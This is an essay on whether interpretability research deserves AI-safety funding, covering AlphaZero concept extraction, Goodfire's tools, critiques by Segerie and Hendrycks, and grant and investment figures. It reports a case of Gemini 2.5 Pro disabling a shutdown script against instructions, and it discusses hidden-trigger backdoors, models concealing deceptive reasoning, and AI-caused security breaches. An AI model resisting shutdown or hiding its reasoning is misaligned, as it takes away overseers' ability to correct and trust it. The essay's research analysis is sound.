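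AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In each position the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explained the choice. For each one they looked for a list of weights *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where *z⁺* is the network's activity along the chosen line and *z⁻* is its activity along a rejected one. This is much like the probe for the Golden Gate Bridge, except that AlphaZero's own preferences replace the labels a researcher would supply.

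Many of the candidates the procedure produced were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned it, trained that version on positions illustrating the concept, and checked whether it then chose the finished program's move in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if the network's activity on AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than its activity on the human games did. That removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

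Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
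| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 52 (46%). In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, which in one line let White give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing the analysis. The same player scored none out of four on puzzles for this concept beforehand and two out of four afterwards.

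The results are encouraging, but the numbers are small. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the gain came from practice or from an easier second set. The experiment on the weaker AlphaZero did include a comparison, and the model learned a concept faster from positions chosen to illustrate it than from random ones. It is also hard to say how much of this knowledge was new. Players already use bishop moves to provoke pawns, and Schut and colleagues suggest that the new part may be the queen sacrifice that followed.

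Bau recommends this study as an example of interpretability that helps people learn. Schut and colleagues hope for a future in which human ability doesn't come second to AI's. That concern is about AI's effects, not about a model misbehaving. They search AlphaZero for useful ideas, and their method has no step that would find a hidden goal, so research on hidden goals would need separate funding.

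Goodfire, whose chief scientist Tom McGrath was one of the chess researchers, has applied the same idea to medicine. Its customer Prima Mente had a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente needed to narrow down the many signals the model might be using before it could test them in the laboratory and move towards regulatory approval. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) traces most of the model's performance to nine sparse autoencoder features, all strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected chemical marks on the DNA to matter most.

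They then built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths. On 25 people from a separate study, it scored 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier based on the chemical marks scored 0.55. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the first score runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and overlaps heavily with the interval for the second. The researchers warn that fragment length might reflect how the data was collected instead of the disease. Goodfire is less cautious on its *Life Sciences* page, where it calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). The finding is still a promising hypothesis, but a customer wanted it for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

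### Tools that pay their way

Goodfire is building its platform for two uses: scientific discovery and what it calls intentional design, using interpretability to control what a model learns. McGrath makes the case for intentional design in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data or the training procedure, and train it again. McGrath wants them to see in advance what the model would learn from each example and to choose which of those lessons it learns.

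He gives the example of a model that trains on correct arithmetic written in pirate slang. By default it gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Training works by computing a gradient, which shows how small changes inside the model would affect its error. Goodfire breaks this down using a sparse autoencoder. For each feature it calculates

score = average over tokens of f × (g · d),

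where *f* is how active the feature is, *d* is the feature's direction and *g* is the gradient at that point in the model. The scores indicate which features the example would affect. In this case they include arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

If a user complains about the pirate talk, software could find the features with matching labels and keep them out of the update. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns to represent the same thing another way. McGrath says that other algorithms avoid this problem. He acknowledges that developers could remove pirate talk by more ordinary means, such as training on pairs of answers with and without the slang, but claims that intentional design has the advantage of working on each example during training and needing no extra data.

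Much of the appeal for McGrath is feedback. He finds most proposed interpretability benchmarks unconvincing because they measure something with no clear link to results that matter, or require abilities that seem far off. The obvious test of intentional design is whether the tools make training produce the desired result. Better interpretability should mean better control, so researchers can make progress step by step without first understanding a whole model. In an early example, Goodfire halved a language model's rate of hallucinations, or confident false statements, by using a probe to reward the model during training. Other researchers dispute this use of internal readings.

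This kind of feedback reliably shows whether training worked, but it is weaker evidence about whether the researchers' explanation was right. A probe might lower the hallucination rate even if it detects only something correlated with hallucination. The feedback also provides little evidence of interpretability's value unless someone tests simpler methods too. When Wu and colleagues made that comparison for steering, ordinary prompting performed better.

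Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, makes the commercial case in the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability* by comparing AI developers to programmers, who expect to be able to inspect, debug and edit their software. Nobody can do this reliably for neural networks. Like Potts, Ho cites the flattering version of GPT-4o. Before its release, OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "off", but they had no good way to trace that impression to a cause. Ho treats the episode as evidence of demand, while Potts treats it as evidence that interpretability hadn't yet helped. They can both be right, since a tool that solved the problem would have had an obvious buyer.

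Ho also argues that scientific models are a good place to develop interpretability tools. These models usually learn from measurements of the physical world, so researchers can check an interpretation against known facts. For example, Goodfire's team recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the internal activity of a model trained on DNA. A language model's representation of honesty is much harder to check this way. If Ho is right, commercial work in biology could improve methods that safety researchers use later.

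But it is too early to say that such tools pay for themselves. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft, Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute as partners, but the $150 million it announces came from investors. The company also promises to continue basic research, because the field "would not exist without it". Cammarata's essay on neurons is one product of that policy. So even the commercial argument relies on someone funding science before customers want it, as Goodfire plans to do.

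Goodfire treats safety as something its ordinary work will produce. McGrath suggests that the technique that removes pirate talk could also let a language model with a written set of principles watch every training step and decide what the new model should learn from it. This could prevent surprises like the GPT-4o model that learned malicious behavior from bad car advice. Ho goes further and writes that making AI safer would justify the effort on its own. In its funding statement, the company says that customers and the wider world both want to be able to design, edit and debug models reliably before trusting them with important work. If so, safety doesn't need its own budget. The claim is most plausible for faults that annoy customers, such as hallucinations, and least certain for a model that pleases its customers but has a hidden goal.

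### The national interest

The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to fund interpretability and also to become a customer for it. Its memo builds on a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI that unreliable systems would lose the support of leaders, operators, Congress and the public. The memo argues that if the United States understood its AI systems better, it could use them sooner and with more confidence in military, intelligence and economic work where mistakes have serious consequences.

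The memo describes three faults that interpretability might help fix. Models keep reasoning from old facts after alliances or governments change. They memorise secrets in their training data, which attackers can extract. And carefully worded prompts can bypass their safeguards. Engineers can already edit some facts in a model or make it forget some material, but this often makes the model worse at other tasks. Understanding how models store knowledge might let them make these changes with less damage.

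The Federation recommends that the government name interpretability a strategic priority in its national plan for AI research, and that Congress fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and commitments to buy the results. Agencies would also work with AI companies and interpretability groups to attack systems meant for high-stakes use and study the weaknesses they find. When comparing systems to buy, agencies would count a lack of understanding of a system as part of its cost. That would require ranking systems by how interpretable they are, and the Federation concedes in its memo that such a ranking is currently hard to define.

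This argument is in some tension with Goodfire's. The national plan reserves its strategic priorities for risky research that industry is unlikely to fund because it may not bring quick commercial returns. Goodfire's investors are betting that there will be returns. Both could be right if companies pay for debugging tools and the government pays for theory, but public money for the tools might then replace private money instead of adding to it.

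The Federation mostly expects safety to come with reliability, though it also says that a strong safety strategy needs thorough testing and control measures as well as interpretability. Its argument depends on the assumption that a better understanding of AI will allow the United States to deploy it faster. That assumption holds if researchers look inside a leading American model and find either nothing alarming or a fault they can fix. If they find a serious danger that they can't fix, the safety argument supports holding the model back, while the leadership argument gives officials a reason to deploy it anyway.

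## The case that interpretability is a poor use of safety money

Scientists, companies and governments may have their own reasons to fund interpretability, but a funder who only wants to prevent harm from AI has to compare it with other uses of the money, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or helping governments write rules for AI companies. Some critics believe the safety label attracted money and talented people that could have done more good elsewhere in AI safety. Their argument is about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same resources, so it could be right even if interpretability is useful.

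Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, made the argument at length. He taught the subject himself and regretted steering too many people towards it. He set out to answer a list by Neel Nanda of 20 theories of impact, and ended up disputing almost all of them. Around the turn of 2024–25 he went back over the post and estimated how likely he was to have been right:

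| Claim in 2023 | Later estimate that it was right |
|---|---|
| Other methods usually do the job better | 30–70% |
| Interpretability is a poor guide to future systems | over 90% |
| Auditing a model for deception is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Interpretability gives a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| Successful interpretability could do harm by aiding capabilities | 10–30% |
| Junior researchers should spread out into other work | over 90% |

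### Managing without a look inside

Segerie's most general claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. In 2023, people checked models by talking to them, and interpretability hadn't helped find the prompts that got past GPT's safeguards. In his review, Segerie still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic model.

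Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since supplied a good example for his side, in which it explained a model's behaviour without using interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took precedence. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

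The repair of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests, which came after Segerie's review, is a counterexample. But such a simple use of steering does little to justify years of reverse engineering.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post responding to the Google DeepMind team's change of course, objects to this kind of contest. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, and others then judge their results against methods that skip that work. Projects survive by winning on the chosen measure, whether or not they produce any understanding. This is a reasonable complaint about how to run a science, but a safety funder is paying for protection and should want to know if a cheaper method provides as much of it.

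Segerie's objection about prediction has held up well. Nanda had suggested that interpretability could help people anticipate future systems, and gave the example of induction heads, which show that a model can gain an ability suddenly during training. Segerie replied that researchers could see the jump from behaviour alone, by asking a model to copy a random series of tokens and noting when in training it began to succeed. Interpretability explained the jump afterwards. A commenter answered that nobody expects today's tools to predict the future, and that the hope rests on a much deeper understanding, enough to reverse engineer something like GPT-4. That may be right, but a funder would then be paying now for a benefit that depends on the most ambitious version of the research succeeding.

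### Is a gun detector dangerous?

Segerie was most confident in his criticism of "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features and checking them for dangerous ones. A model with a feature that responds to pictures of guns might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising guns. He compared features to atoms, which reveal little about whether the substance they form is poisonous. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking or knowing that a test is under way, are made of many harmless parts.

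Segerie also borrowed an argument from Evan Hubinger. A model that would seize power given the chance needn't be thinking about it in advance, just as a factory cleaning robot needn't have a plan for waking up in a jungle. An auditor who could read all the model's thoughts might therefore find no plot. Hubinger had sorted interpretability into eight levels of difficulty, and only the two hardest offered some way to combat deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

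Later results weakened Segerie's case against using interpretability for auditing. Sparse autoencoders worked much better than he had expected after friends of his tried the idea without success. He was also very surprised that simple probes could catch a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. By the time of his review, he thought "out of reach" was a little too strong and preferred to say that auditing for deception was much simpler without interpretability. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature, found after the review, is evidence against the comparison with atoms, because turning up that one feature was enough to make a model misbehave. But the researchers already knew about the misbehaviour and were looking for its cause. An auditor who starts with millions of features and no known symptom has a harder job, and Segerie pointed out that a sparse autoencoder trained only on text without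 the trigger wouldn't reveal a feature for the hidden behaviour.

Segerie's preferred alternative was to read what models write. He expected the first dangerous systems to need to reason in English to make complicated plans, and thought developers should do everything they could to keep it that way. The researcher who proposed this hypothesis gave it a 20% chance, but Segerie thought 60% was closer, and at the turn of 2024–25 he thought it seemed to be coming true. The hypothesis looks less secure now that Anthropic's interpretability team reports models solving more problems without writing down their reasoning. Hubinger had objected in the comments that a model could deceive without writing out its deception in readable form, and that training it to stop writing deceptive thoughts might only teach it to hide them. If written reasoning becomes less useful, interpretability becomes more valuable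 even if its tools don't improve.

Segerie also feared two kinds of harm. One was that understanding one small mechanism can make people feel that they understand the whole model, which he still thinks happens. The other was that published findings would help companies build more capable AI, a worry he has mostly withdrawn.

### Fourteen projects out of sixteen

Segerie used participation figures to argue that too much AI safety effort was going into interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, another safety organisation, drew about three times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. He also worried about applicants who tried hard to get into popular interpretability programmes, were turned down and lost their motivation.

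The person who had just run ARENA replied that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that students picked interpretability partly because they spent a lot of time around people who worked on it. This person had also moved into the field and would otherwise have worked in finance. If many recruits had similar alternatives, interpretability isn't taking them from better safety work.

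Leo Gao argued more generally in the same comments that nobody can simply move research effort from one subject to another. Interpretability gives quick feedback, has fairly settled methods and suits people who already know machine learning. Someone who does good work there might do poor work on a vaguer problem that doesn't excite them. Gao thought the field should find the problems that matter and make it easier for people to get excited about them, rather than pursue easy problems for their own sake.

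A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a funder moves a grant from interpretability to a field where each researcher does *r* times as much for safety, and a fraction *m* of the researchers would move with it. The change is worth making only if

m × r > 1.

If the other field is twice as valuable per researcher but only 40% of the interpretability researchers would move to it, moving the grant produces 0.8 times as much value for safety (2 × 0.4), a loss of a fifth. The funder can improve on this by hiring other people for the empty places. Gao's reply therefore defends interpretability funding best when the other fields lack good candidates, and much less well when they have good candidates but no money. Segerie, whose comment Gao was answering, said that AI safety was short of funding but gave no figures. If Segerie is right, Gao's reply is weaker.

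Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's post and thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. But he agreed that, going by Segerie's numbers for junior projects, people were "probably overweighting" interpretability. ARENA and other courses later broadened what they teach.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, had doubts well before Segerie's post. He left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because he was sceptical of the mechanistic approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule.

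Their main argument is that leading models are probably too large to summarize in an explanation that a person can keep in mind. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while the explanation would be perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If that much compression were possible, they reason, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

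The size of models is a good argument against reverse engineering a whole model into something a person can hold in their head, but few researchers need that. Ryan Greenblatt, another sceptic of the mechanistic approach, estimated in a comment on Segerie's post that a successful account of a model with a trillion weights would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. People would search it for answers instead of reading it through. Someone investigating a single incident would need far less, so size is a much weaker objection to work on particular oversight questions.

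Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern did not hold when a team tried a different collection of text. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did a single task. The group of components they found explained the model's behavior less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

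The verdict is too harsh, though these disappointments are real. The essay doesn't discuss the hidden-goal exercise from earlier that year, and it came out before the Sonnet 4.5 repair. Some of the methods that beat sparse autoencoders, such as probes, also use a model's internal activity.

Hendrycks's alternative is closer to interpretability than the essay's title suggests. He favours representation engineering, which looks for patterns spread across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, much like steering. He and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. He helped develop the method, so he isn't a neutral judge of competing approaches, but he may well be right that it improves safety more while requiring less understanding of how models work.

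When Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in 2025, Hendrycks commented that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He blamed a "genius worship culture" in the AI safety community, particularly towards Chris Olah. So many readers disagreed that he added a note saying he was surprised. His explanation is hard to test, because people who defer to Olah and people who find Olah's arguments convincing would make the same choices. A commenter on Segerie's post gave some anecdotal support, describing promising students who had put a lot of time into mechanistic interpretability mostly because prominent people and organisations recommended it, to an extent that seemed bad for the students' own thinking.

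### Moon rockets and missiles

Deference might explain why researchers would join an overrated field, but not why anyone would keep paying them. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a short forum post, suggests a reason by comparing the field to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. This surprised the writer until a friend explained that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Scientists could feel part of a great adventure while their government got better missiles. On this view, interpretability researchers believe they are saving the world while AI companies get tools for finding inefficiencies in their models. The post advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, instead of whether they can imagine someone using it for good.

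The history only partly fits the analogy. The missile and space programmes shared technology and suppliers, and the MIT laboratory that designed Apollo's guidance system had also worked on guidance for the Polaris missile. But much of the technology went from missiles to spacecraft. The United States had intercontinental missiles that could hit Soviet cities in service by 1959, about a decade before the Moon landing, and American astronauts first reached orbit on a modified one in 1962. Prestige was also an openly stated reason for going to the Moon, so the public and real reasons differed less than the analogy requires.

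It also fits AI unevenly, because philanthropies have no models to make more efficient. AI companies do, but Amodei has openly promised to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to hide that motive. People still dispute why companies hire interpretability researchers. In a later note on the post, the writer mentions two other explanations from commenters, that the work prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs and that companies find it easy to evaluate.

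Even if the analogy were exact, it would show that a backer with another motive can pay for a whole project, since Apollo did put people on the Moon. The risk for safety is that a company may stop paying once interpretability tools are good enough to improve its products but can't yet find a hidden goal in a model.

### What the critics would buy instead

Segerie would put more money into work that helps governments and companies coordinate, including benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, technical standards for audits and licences, demonstrations that justifiably frighten people, and public outreach. He is also interested in adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. He argued that enough coordination would keep everyone alive but no amount of interpretability could guarantee that, just as atomic bombs are still dangerous even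 though people understand exactly how they work.

Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, pointed out that much of this applies to any attempt to build well-behaved models, so the post should have argued against alignment research in general. Segerie largely agreed, and thought that most safety funding went to alignment and too little to governance. In his review, he judged that the work he had recommended had since done more for safety than interpretability had. Like Hendrycks, he has a stake in the answer, because he co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to do more of that work.

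The critic who drew the rocket analogy instead wants careful philosophy and mathematics about superintelligent systems that pursue goals much more coherently than today's models do. A funder persuaded by all three critics would still have to choose between their proposals, and the case for each needs as much scrutiny as the case for interpretability. Ngo complained that Segerie had listed his alternatives without really arguing for them, and Segerie conceded that he hadn't yet made the positive case for governance.

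None of the three critiques calls for ending the field. Segerie wrote that there should probably be "a non-zero amount of researchers" working on it. Hendrycks and Hiscott would let mechanistic research continue with fewer resources, and would plan on the assumption that it will fail. The rocket post accepts that interpretability could help with moderately superhuman systems, but calls the effort out of proportion to its promise. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, interprets his claim as being that the research won't noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of possible futures. That claim is easier to refute than the one about opportunity cost, which would hold even if interpretability helped quite a lot.

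Potts, who defends the field, accepts that it may be reasonable to be cautious about over-investing in any one kind of interpretability research. But the critics don't say what share of safety money interpretability gets now or should get. Segerie's figures count students and hackathon participants, and a field can be popular with beginners without taking much of the budget.

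## Did the safety argument bring the money and the people?

Interpretability may receive a smaller share of safety money than its popularity with students suggests. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2024 it recorded $28 million in grants for technical safety research, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarking, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). The remaining $9 million or so went to all other technical safety research, including interpretability.

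That is one funder in one year, and it doesn't show whether the safety argument brought in the money. Most of the evidence is what funders and investors said about their own motives, which is stronger evidence when they acted on it. If a funder turns down applicants whose work has no bearing on safety, the argument clearly affects who gets funded. An investor who mentions safety in a press release may have bought the shares for other reasons.

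### Grants with a condition attached

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Olah wrote one part of the request, which Bergal and Beckstead published as *Interpretability* (2021). Olah argued that testing can catch the safety problems people anticipate, and that reverse engineering could help auditors catch the rest. Two months later Anthropic's paper on transformers opened with much the same argument and made it well known.

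Olah also thought that fully reverse engineering any modern neural network might make society much more willing to invest in this kind of work. Nobody fully understood any non-trivial network at the time. Researchers had come closest with the image classifier InceptionV1, where they had reverse engineered about 30% of the neurons.

Open Philanthropy announced the awards in April 2022. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists a total of $14.5 million for all the research directions in the request. Open Philanthropy also published a version of the page that lists $15.7 million and one more interpretability researcher, Surya Ganguli of Stanford. Neither version breaks down the total by subject. In the $14.5 million version, six of the 24 named recipients worked on interpretability. Equal shares would have given those six about $3.6 million together, but the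 real shares were probably unequal.

Later grants are easier to identify. Open Philanthropy gave David Bau's lab at Northeastern University $562,128 to study the inner workings of language models, then another $1,095,017 under *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024). It also gave Harvard $1 million for work led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas on how far language models internally represent the user and themselves. It gave a further $737,000 to a group led by Atticus Geiger, under *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work*. Part of that grant paid for free course materials and mentoring to train new researchers. All four grants come from the budget for "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" and total $3.4 million.

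Open Philanthropy had become choosier by the time it published *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It planned to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 research areas, seven of them grouped under model transparency. It marked eight areas as favourites, but only one of these came from the transparency group, and it concerned using knowledge of a model's internals for realistic tasks. Open Philanthropy observed that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat methods that don't look inside the model. It also warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its motives, chiefly the danger that AI systems could pursue goals nobody gave them.

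Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, set a stricter condition. Its 2026 pilot offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for ways to detect and correct deceptive behaviour in language models. It ruled out interpretability work with no clear application to deception, even if that work helped scientists in other fields. If the pilot goes well, the foundation may invest much more. On its programme page, *AI Interpretability*, the foundation says its underlying concern is trust, because people can't easily check the reasoning behind a model's answer. That concern is broader than an AI takeover, but applicants still had to address a safety problem to qualify.

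These grants are the clearest cases of money that depended on the safety argument, but they probably increased interpretability funding by less than their total value. Many recipients were established academics who could have applied elsewhere, and some would have found the money. The grants may have added no money to AI safety as a whole, because Open Philanthropy had set money aside for AI risk and could have spent more of it on evaluations if there had been no good case for interpretability. A grant can therefore be a pure gain for interpretability researchers and still have the opportunity cost that the field's critics complain about.

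### One lab with two kinds of backer

Governments have mostly funded interpretability for reasons other than safety. DARPA's explainable AI programme, meant to help users judge when to trust a machine, began four years before Open Philanthropy's request for proposals.

Bau's lab provides something close to a comparison, because it has raised money both with and without the safety argument. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a Bau-led computing service that lets researchers study the inside of large models. In *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, Northeastern University justifies the project by the growing gap between how well AI works and how well scientists can explain it, and mentions health care as one area where explanations matter. The grant is more than five times the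 total of the two grants that Open Philanthropy made to Bau's lab alone.

The comparison is rough because the NSF was buying equipment for researchers across the country. It does show that a public science agency will spend heavily on interpretability without an argument about catastrophic risk. But Bau had been receiving safety funding since April 2022, and those earlier grants may have helped the lab win the larger NSF grant.

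The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, but set no budget. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. In a memo that came out of an AI safety fellowship, the Federation of American Scientists also calls for DARPA and NSF funding, on grounds of national leadership. Concern about safety can therefore bring in money indirectly, through people who choose a different argument to suit their audience.

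Britain is the main exception. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was created because of safety concerns. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a forum post based on a hand-built database of the field's history, credits the institute with $159 million, but only an unknown part of that concerns interpretability.

### What did Goodfire's investors buy?

In April 2025, less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised $50 million. Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic took part. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes both investors. Deedy Das of Menlo said Goodfire would help enterprises "truly understand, guide, and control" their AI systems. Anthropic's Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, which would be a foundation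 for developing powerful AI responsibly.

The lead investor described a product, while the AI company that also invested gave a safety reason. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, an early collaborator, praised Goodfire's tools for extracting biological concepts from Evo 2, the institute's DNA model. Goodfire could offer each of them something without deciding which use would be most profitable.

The second round, of $150 million, valued the company at $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported the round on 5 February. B Capital led it, and the other investors included Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation was about to offer grants for research on deception. The announcement doesn't quote any of the investors. Goodfire called alignment "nonnegotiable", but it was also selling a platform to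 businesses and scientists. An investor could accept both the commitment to alignment and the business plan without caring whether AI might one day escape human control.

The $200 million does not prove that interpretability no longer needs the safety argument. Goodfire had hired people who learned interpretability research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it told investors that its researchers had written three of the most-cited papers in mechanistic interpretability. Safety-minded employers had paid for some of that experience, but not all of it. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 essay on circuits, which made its case entirely on scientific grounds.

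On 16 November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation, and that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with the company several times. Seyfferth (2026) covered the story in Germany the same day, in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*. Also that day, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors of its models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

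The timing of the talks suggests that OpenAI may have wanted help with security incidents. The Information reported that its staff were scrambling that summer to understand how its AI had caused breaches inside and outside the company. Finding the cause of such breaches is a matter of oversight, but a company that answers to customers and lawyers has reason to do it even if it doesn't believe in a future catastrophe. Altman's interest in Cammarata's work suggests that OpenAI may also have seen a promising line of basic research, or it may simply have wanted a strong team that a rival had already backed.

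### Why these figures don't make a total

| Date | Payer | Amount | What the figure measures | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $14.5–15.7 million | Grants for several kinds of safety research | Understanding and aligning AI |
| 2022–2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1.7 million | Two later grants to Bau's lab | Risks from advanced AI |
| 2024 | NSF | $9 million | A shared computing service | Explaining how large models work |
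| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy | about $40 million | Planned spending on 21 areas | Misaligned AI |
| April 2025 | Menlo, Anthropic and others | $50 million | Shares in Goodfire | Control for businesses; responsible development |
| February 2026 | B Capital and others | $150 million | Shares in Goodfire | None quoted from investors |
| 2026 | Schmidt Sciences | $0.3–1 million | Range for each project | Detecting and correcting deception |
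| November 2026 | OpenAI | over $5 billion | Reported price for buying Goodfire | None reported; talks during an inquiry into breaches |

A total of these amounts would combine money already spent, money people planned to spend, and a price that nobody has paid. Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation is also easy to mistake for funding. If it includes the new cash, as SiliconANGLE's wording suggests, investors paid $150 million for 12% of the company, and the other $1.1 billion is an estimate of what the rest would sell for. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, the $5 billion would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders. Research spending might have risen afterwards, or OpenAI might have moved the staff to other work.

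Grant labels also obscure how much money went to interpretability. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts only about $1 million in interpretability grants, out of roughly $764 million in itemised grants to the whole field since 2005. That total must be too low, because Open Philanthropy's four grants to Northeastern, Harvard and Geiger's group alone come to $3.4 million. Much of the missing money is probably listed under other headings. The database puts $326 million under "field-building", which covers training programmes and regranting funds and could reasonably include Geiger's mentoring.

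By the same post's calculation, scientific attention to interpretability, measured by papers, is about 37 times what its grants would predict. With $3.4 million in grants, the figure would fall to around 11. That is still a large gap, and the post's count of papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 257 in 2023 and 657 in 2025. But its search included probing, which language researchers were doing before the safety argument became prominent. Universities and companies also fund research that doesn't appear in lists of grants.

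How a single grant is classified can affect the total for interpretability funding more than all the other grants combined. In August 2023, four people who give out money through Manifund, an online grants platform, provided $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside networks during training. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, and Coefficient Giving awarded it $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. If all of that counted as interpretability, this one grant would be four times the planned budget of the 2025 call, but excluding it would leave out a group that started in the field.

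*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026, while Schmidt Sciences goes from $10 million to $20 million over the same period. These totals don't separate out interpretability, so they don't show whether the safety argument brought it money. If Coefficient Giving spent even 5% of its 2026 total on interpretability, that would be $50 million, more than it planned for all 21 areas of the 2025 call.

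The largest gap in the funding data is spending by AI companies, which don't publish what their interpretability teams cost. To pick round numbers, a team of 30 people who each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing would cost $30 million a year. At that rate, one company would spend more in about six months than the whole 2022 round of alignment grants. Estimating how much interpretability depends on safety donors from public grants alone leaves out what may be the field's biggest funders.

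### Who joins, and why

Safety programmes have clearly sent many people into interpretability. The most useful figure would be the share of trainees at MATS and similar programmes who choose it each year. Single snapshots are a poor substitute, but those from 2023 are consistent. Interpretability dominated the final projects at ARENA in June 2023. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, 17 safety experts interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance research. Everyone in the sample already took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Students who asked such people for advice would have heard a lot of enthusiasm for interpretability.

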